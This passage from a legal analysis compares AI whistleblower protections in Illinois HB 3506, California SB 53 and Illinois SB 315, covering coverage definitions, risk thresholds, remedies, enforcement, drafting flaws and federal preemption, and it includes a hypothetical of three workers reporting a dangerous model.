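California's SB 53 is clearly stronger than HB 3506 on injunctions. Under SB 53, a court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred, and it must consider whether the case would deter other covered employees from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order. HB 3506 allowed injunctions but did not make them easier to get. A quick order could be worth more to a researcher with unvested stock than damages several years later.

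HB 3506 was more explicit about monetary remedies, since it copied the Whistleblower Act's list of remedies. California's Section 1107.1 mentions only injunctions and attorney's fees, and leaves other remedies to the rest of California law. Sophie Luskin (2025) warns in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that this omission will lead to litigation over what employees can recover. LawAI is less worried because it reads the general Labor Code remedies as applying.

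### Criticisms that also apply to HB 3506

LawAI's main criticism of SB 53 is that it is unclear who counts as a covered employee. The definition of a critical safety incident includes some thefts of model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, so a broad reading would cover anyone who works on information security. A narrow reading would cover only the part of the safety team that handles catastrophic risk. A worker has to guess which reading applies before reporting, and could lose her job if she is wrong. HB 3506 avoided this problem for employees by covering all of them. But its wording for contractors, "assessing, managing, or addressing critical risk", was nearly the same as SB 53's, so contractors would have faced the same uncertainty.

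California's single-incident rule excludes a model that might kill hundreds of people in separate events. HB 3506's committee text had a milder version of this flaw. It required harm "through an incident" of a listed type, while the introduced text said "through any of the following". A company could have argued that "an incident" means one incident, though the phrase is less explicit than California's "single".

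LawAI also objects that a risk of 49 deaths falls short of SB 53's threshold, and that workers can rarely estimate a death toll for a new kind of risk. HB 3506 was worse because its threshold was 100 deaths. Illinois employees could have relied instead on the Whistleblower Act, which has no such threshold, but independent contractors could not.

The criticism that penalties for retaliation are too small applies to both bills. SB 53 left California's $10,000 fine for retaliation unchanged but set fines of up to $1 million for breaching the safety duties, and HB 3506 had the same imbalance. Neither bill protects a worker who warns the public, even when the danger is imminent.

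A whistleblower's report also needs to reach someone who can act on it. According to LawAI, California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law. HB 3506 was stronger on this point. Section 35 of the bill, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, would have let the state's Attorney General seek an injunction against a large developer whose activities posed "an imminent threat of catastrophic harm to the public".

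California law gives some confidentiality to employees who go to the authorities. The hotline law requires officials to keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review, and SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports to the Attorney General from public records requests. HB 3506 had neither safeguard. LawAI also criticizes SB 53 for not requiring confidentiality for reports to the authorities, which is only partly right given these protections.

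Luskin, who researches AI policy at Princeton University, raises several other points:

- **Standard of belief.** She objects that California demands more than good faith. HB 3506 required only good faith for protection from retaliation.
- **Federal activity.** She points to atomic tests in Nevada as lawful government work that harmed people. HB 3506 did not exclude such risks, but its definition of retaliation left out anything a company did at the federal government's "express and specific direction or request".
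- **Congress.** She doubts whether a member of Congress is a "federal authority". It is just as doubtful whether one is a "government or law enforcement agency", the phrase in HB 3506.
- **Arbitration and deadlines.** SB 53 allows agreements that send disputes to private arbitration, and it sets no time limit for suing. HB 3506 did not address either matter.

### The case for narrow coverage

Supporters of the limit argue that it produces better-informed reports, an advantage that LawAI concedes, because people whose job is to assess catastrophic risk know which test results are alarming and which are routine. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups wrote in a letter to the legislature that researchers often disagree about what counts as a risk, and that terms like "specific and substantial danger" are too subjective to give companies a clear standard.

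The other argument is secrecy. Gandhi told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly against the companies. Frontier developers hold model weights and research methods that rivals and foreign governments want, and each extra disclosure could leak them. The trade groups worried in particular about how safely state agencies would store what companies sent them.

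Neither argument justifies California's limit on who is protected. The reasonable cause test already screens out badly informed reports, because a salesperson with only a rumor would fail it. Excluding contractors makes reports less informed, since outside red-teamers may know a model's dangers better than most of the developer's staff. As for secrets, SB 53 protects only reports made to officials or to people inside the company, and the safety staff it covers tend to know the most dangerous details anyway. A rule on how employees should handle sensitive material in a report would protect secrets more directly than a limit on who may report.

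The argument about clarity is stronger. Lawbreaking is easier to define than danger, and claims from thousands of employees over disputed forecasts would be costly for a company. But the term "covered employee" is vague, which adds a second uncertainty.

### The federal proposal and SB 53's first year

Critics of SB 53 prefer the broader AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley proposed in Congress in May 2025. As Luskin describes it, the bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report an AI security vulnerability or violation in good faith. It sets no minimum death toll or dollar amount, and it would void arbitration agreements. It would also settle the question of location raised by HB 3506, since a federal law would apply in both Chicago and San Francisco. The bill had not passed when Luskin wrote in October 2025, and it will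 lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress enacts it first.

Starting January 1, 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an anonymized yearly summary of the covered employees' reports that the office has reviewed. The summary will provide the first official figures on the use of SB 53's protections, but it will not include reports that stay inside companies.

A California Senate floor analysis, *SB 53*, relayed a warning that the bill did not make clear who would enforce its whistleblower provisions. It also projected costs for both the Labor Commissioner and the state Department of Justice. The department wanted eight staff for its work under the whole act and said it could not do that work without new funding.

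OpenAI fired three safety researchers whom it accuses of sharing confidential information with a private organization. Section 1107.1 does not protect such disclosures, a limit that may matter in their case. But if the researchers are covered employees and had also warned their managers about a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53, they could argue that those warnings were a contributing factor in their firing. OpenAI would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway.

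## Illinois's 2026 law, SB 315, and what it kept from HB 3506

Illinois legislators returned to frontier AI in early 2026. Besides Didech's new House bill, HB 4705, three competing bills appeared in the Senate, and only one of them protected whistleblowers:

- SB 3261, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would have barred policies and contracts that stop any employee from making a report protected by the Whistleblower Act, and would have made the largest developers run an anonymous internal channel.
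- SB 3312, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), followed California's SB 53 so closely that one clause still mentioned "the State of California", but it left out the whistleblower chapter.
- SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, had no whistleblower provision and would have shielded developers from liability for mass deaths or billion-dollar damage if they published safety documents and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

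SB 3312 went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026). By then its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, had moved its title and much of its text into SB 315.

### How SB 315 passed

SB 315 was apparently a placeholder. Senator Don Harmon had filed it in January 2025 under the title "Business-Tech", and it stalled on April 11, 2025, the same day as HB 3506. On May 11, 2026, Edly-Allen filed the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which replaced the bill's entire text. The amendment added a whistleblower section and yearly outside audits, which SB 3312 had lacked.

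The bill then passed in about two weeks. The Senate Executive Committee backed a second amendment 13 to 0 on May 20, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 315* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that the Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on May 21, the day Didech became its chief House sponsor, and that the House passed it 110 to 0 on May 27. Didech immediately filed a motion to reconsider the vote and withdrew it on May 29, the date the record gives for passage by both houses. The motion probably explains why accounts differ on when the bill passed.

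Two of the four Republicans who had voted against HB 3506 in committee, Norine Hammond and Jeff Keicher, co-sponsored SB 315. The record does not explain their change of position, but OpenAI and Anthropic both approved of the new bill, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips in *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. Critics said it harms innovation and "picks winners", according to Reed (2026) in *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, ‘picks winners’*.

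Governor Pritzker signed the bill in Chicago on July 6, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The Daily Herald reported that he said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to. The law, Public Act 104-0538, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

### What section 20 protects

Section 20 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains the whistleblower rules, most of which come from California's SB 53. It protects only covered employees, and it defines "covered employee" and "catastrophic risk" as California does. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information they disclose shows either a violation of the Act or a catastrophic risk that makes the developer's work a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety.

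A covered employee may report to:

- the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the Act;
- the Attorney General, including through the office's Workplace Rights Hotline;
- a federal authority;
- a person with authority over the employee;
- another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem.

The emergency agency is the main addition to California's list. Developers must send it their reports of critical safety incidents, and the largest developers must also send summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. Its staff could compare a worker's warning with what the company reported.

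Section 20(a) bars gag clauses in rules, policies and contracts. Section 20(b) forbids developers from entering into contracts that prevent a covered employee from making a disclosure protected by the Whistleblower Act. California's parallel rule refers to section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which covers only lawbreaking. The Illinois rule is broader because the Whistleblower Act also protects good faith reports of danger and sets no minimum death toll. A safety evaluator's exit agreement therefore could not stop her from telling a state agency about a danger to twenty people.

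The Whistleblower Act's ban on gag policies does not mention contracts. Section 20(b) closes that gap, but only for covered employees. It may also miss older agreements, since it forbids a developer to "enter into" such a contract but does not mention enforcing one. A company could argue that section 20(b) does not cover a contract signed in 2026. That contract still could not block a report of catastrophic risk, because section 20(a) does forbid enforcement.

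The rules on notices to staff match California's. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, with the same monthly updates and quarterly reports as in California. A covered employee needs only a good faith belief to use it.

One badly drafted sentence in section 20(a) forbids a developer to adopt or enforce a "rule, regulation, policy, or contract" that retaliates against an employee. Read literally, it may not cover a manager who retaliates by firing someone on their own initiative. A court would probably read it as banning retaliation in general, since few companies write retaliation into a policy.

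### What survived from HB 3506

| | HB 3506 committee text | SB 53 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees protected when they report a lawful danger | All | Covered employees | Covered employees |
| Contractors and unpaid advisors | Protected if they work on critical risk | Not protected | Not protected |
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Ban on gag clauses in contracts | No | Yes | Yes |
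| Records of internal reports | Kept for seven years | No set period | No set period |
| Yearly outside audit | Required | Not required | Required from 2028 |
| Right to sue over retaliation | In the bill itself | In the law itself | Through the Whistleblower Act |

The yearly audit is the clearest similarity between HB 3506 and SB 315. The Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* describes the audit as Illinois's addition to elements taken from California and New York laws. HB 3506 is a plausible source for the requirement, since Didech sponsored both Illinois bills in the House. But SB 3261 and California's vetoed SB 1047 also required yearly audits, and the text of SB 315 does not name a source.

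The other similarity is that section 20(f) of SB 315 leaves the Whistleblower Act in force alongside the new law's own protections, as HB 3506 would have. The section specifically preserves the right of employees who are not covered to report violations of the new law. Unlike HB 3506, SB 315 also amends the Whistleblower Act itself.

Contractors lost the most protection. HB 3506 would have covered even an independent red-teamer. SB 3261 would have used the Whistleblower Act's definition of an employee, which includes contractors who work under the company's control. SB 315 does not define "employee", so a contractor on a developer's safety team could argue for protection under section 20, but the company could dispute it.

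SB 315 also dropped the Attorney General's power under HB 3506 to ask a court to stop activities that posed an imminent threat of catastrophic harm, which would have made warnings more useful. Section 25 of the new law provides only for fines, and only after a violation. However, Illinois has a clearer source of money for enforcement than California, because large frontier developers must pay fees that cover the cost of administering the Act. California's justice department said it could not do its work under SB 53 without new funding.

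### Who can enforce the ban on retaliation

Section 25 allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Large frontier developers can be fined if they fail to publish or send required documents, make false statements about risk, skip an audit, fail to report an incident or break their own safety framework. The list does not include retaliation, gag clauses or the lack of an internal channel. The Attorney General might argue that the written notice to staff is a required document and that a company can be fined for never sending it.

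Only the Attorney General can sue for these fines. Section 25(d) adds that nothing in the Act creates "a private right of action associated with violations of this Act". That sentence first appeared in Edly-Allen's second amendment, which the Illinois General Assembly dates to May 19. The law firm FMG, in *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill*, also reads the bill as giving individuals no right to sue.

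A worker who loses her job would therefore need to sue under the Whistleblower Act, whose remedies include reinstatement and back pay. Section 15 of that Act already protects good faith reports to a government agency or a supervisor about lawbreaking or danger. SB 315 adds section 15(e), which bars retaliation against employees who in good faith disclose, or threaten to disclose, a violation of the new AI law.

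A company might respond that the disclaimer also blocks lawsuits under section 15(e), because both came from the same public act. The worker probably has the better argument. She would be suing over a breach of the Whistleblower Act, under a right that existed before SB 315, and section 30 of SB 315 preserves existing rights and remedies. The Attorney General could also sue on her behalf under the Whistleblower Act.

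Section 15(e) does not say who must receive the report, while the older subsections name government agencies, public proceedings, supervisors, officers and board members. Read literally, section 15(e) would protect an employee who told a newspaper or a nonprofit that her company had violated the AI law. A good argument for this reading is that the older subsections already protect reports of any violation of state law to officials and superiors, so section 15(e) would add almost nothing if it covered only the same recipients.

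The argument against the broad reading is that section 20 lists recipients carefully, and legislators would have been unlikely to protect disclosures to the press without saying so. Legislatures also sometimes repeat a protection for emphasis. Until a court decides, an employee who goes to a journalist would be taking a serious risk. If the broad reading prevailed, Illinois would protect some disclosures to private groups, the kind at issue in the OpenAI firings. The disclosure would still have to concern a violation of the AI law, so a warning about dangerous but lawful conduct would not qualify.

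Section 15(e) is also narrower because it protects someone who discloses a "violation", while the older subsections protect someone who believes in good faith that there is one. A company could argue that section 15(e) doesn't cover an honest mistake. An employee who reported to an agency or a supervisor could avoid that dispute by relying on the older subsections.

Some of the rights in section 20 may have no remedy. Suppose a covered employee reports a danger that breaks no law to a colleague who investigates safety problems but manages nobody. Section 20 protects the report, but section 25 sets no fine for punishing the employee. The Whistleblower Act does not list such a colleague as a recipient, and section 15(e) covers only violations. She would be safer if she also sent the report to her manager. Gag clauses raise a similar problem, although a court would probably refuse to enforce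 a contract term that section 20 forbids.

The AI law also cites the wrong section in a confidentiality provision. Section 15(f)(5) exempts from public records requests "any covered employee report made under Section 30", but the whistleblower rules are in section 20. Section 30 deals with the law's relationship to other laws. Both HB 3506 and SB 3261 had their whistleblower rules in section 30, so a drafter may have carried the number over from one of them. A court would probably correct the error, since nobody can make a report under section 30. Even then, the exemption would cover only reports by covered employees, so other staff would have to look elsewhere in public records law for protection.

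### What workers can report in 2027

The whistleblower rules take effect a year before some of the duties whose violations they help expose. Large frontier developers do not have to publish and follow a safety framework until January 1, 2028, and yearly audits start no earlier than that date. Edly-Allen's first amendment would have started both in 2027.

This delay matters most when a company breaks a safety promise. Suppose a developer publishes a framework to comply with California law, promises in it to run a biological weapons test before each release, and skips the test in 2027. An employee in Chicago could not easily call this a violation of Illinois law. Under the reasoning in *Perez*, the Whistleblower Act's protection for reports of lawbreaking also does not cover breaches of another state's law. She would need to show that skipping the test created a danger, or that the company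 lied about it.

Several duties do begin on January 1, 2027, and employees can report breaches of them immediately:

- Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model.
- They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.
- They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe it occurred, compared with 15 days in California.
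- Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the emergency agency, including their ownership and contact details.

If the company in the example falsely told the public that it had completed the test, the statement would probably violate the Illinois law even in 2027.

The emergency agency must publish its first yearly report by January 1, 2029. The report must cover critical safety incidents but need not count whistleblower reports, so Illinois may have little public evidence of whether workers use section 20. California's Attorney General, by contrast, must summarize that state's whistleblower reports each year from 2027.

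### Three workers who report the same danger

Suppose three people work on the same model: a staff safety evaluator, a staff infrastructure engineer, and an outside contractor who tests models for several companies from her own office. Each believes in good faith, and on reasonable grounds, that the model could give expert help with a biological weapon that would kill 70 people in one attack. The information is not public, and the developer has broken no law. All three warn the state Attorney General, and the company retaliates.

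The table assumes that each person works in the state whose law applies. The last column shows the general Illinois law that would have applied alongside HB 3506 and will apply alongside SB 315.

| | HB 3506 committee text | SB 53 | SB 315, section 20 | Illinois Whistleblower Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluator | Not protected at 70 deaths alone | Protected | Protected | Protected if the danger is "substantial and specific" |
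| Infrastructure engineer | Not protected at 70 deaths alone | Probably not protected | Probably not protected | Protected if the danger is "substantial and specific" |
| Outside contractor | Not protected at 70 deaths alone | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected if truly independent |

HB 3506 would have protected none of the three workers on these facts because its threshold was more than 100 people killed or seriously injured. But an attack that killed 70 people would probably injure others. If the workers also expected 31 serious injuries, for a total of 101, HB 3506 would have protected all three. The contractor would qualify because her work involves assessing critical risk.

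Both newer laws protect the safety evaluator. In California she can sue under SB 53 itself, which makes retaliation easier to prove. In Illinois, section 20 prohibits the retaliation, but she would have to sue under the Whistleblower Act. She could not rely on section 15(e) because nobody has violated the AI law. She would have to use the older protection for reports of danger, and the company could dispute whether the danger was "specific".

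For this kind of report, SB 315 therefore adds little to what the evaluator could recover after being fired. It helps her earlier, because the company must tell her about her rights, may not silence her by contract and, if it is a large developer, must give her an anonymous reporting channel.

The infrastructure engineer is better off in Illinois than in California, because the Illinois Whistleblower Act gives her the same claim it gives the evaluator. Neither SB 53 nor section 20 protects her unless she counts as a covered employee, which she might if her job includes protecting model weights from theft. California's general whistleblower statute does not help her either, since the danger is lawful. The Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* describes SB 315 as protecting "employees raising safety concerns", but in her case the protection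 comes from the older Whistleblower Act.

The outside contractor has no clear protection under any law in force. She could use the new state mechanism that lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but it does not cover warnings about a future attack or stop the developer from ending her contract.

### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

In late 2025, President Trump issued an executive order against state regulation of AI. It directed the US attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that are more than "minimally burdensome" and threatened to withhold some federal grants, the Associated Press reported in June 2026. The administration also urged Congress to override state AI laws that conflict with its policy. While SB 315 awaited Pritzker's signature that June, the White House had given no indication that it had sued a state over an AI law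 or withheld money. A bipartisan House draft had met strong criticism from members of both parties.

Overriding SB 315 would take an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling, since an executive order cannot repeal a state law. The effect on whistleblowers would depend on the wording of the override. A federal law that displaced state rules on frontier AI could remove section 20 but leave the Illinois Whistleblower Act in place, because that Act applies to employers in every industry. The infrastructure engineer would then lose almost nothing, but the safety evaluator would lose her notice, internal channel and protection from gag contracts.

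Section 17 of SB 315 also lets the emergency agency designate a federal law or guidance document that a developer can follow as an alternative way to comply. The federal standard must have equivalent rules on incident reports and outside audits, but the section does not expressly require it to protect whistleblowers. Edly-Allen's first amendment would have limited this option to incident reporting, while the enacted version refers to compliance with the whole Act. A company might therefore argue that following a designated federal standard excuses it from section 20. However, the law treats the company as compliant only "to the extent" that it meets the federal standard, which weakens that argument because it suggests that duties with no federal equivalent remain.
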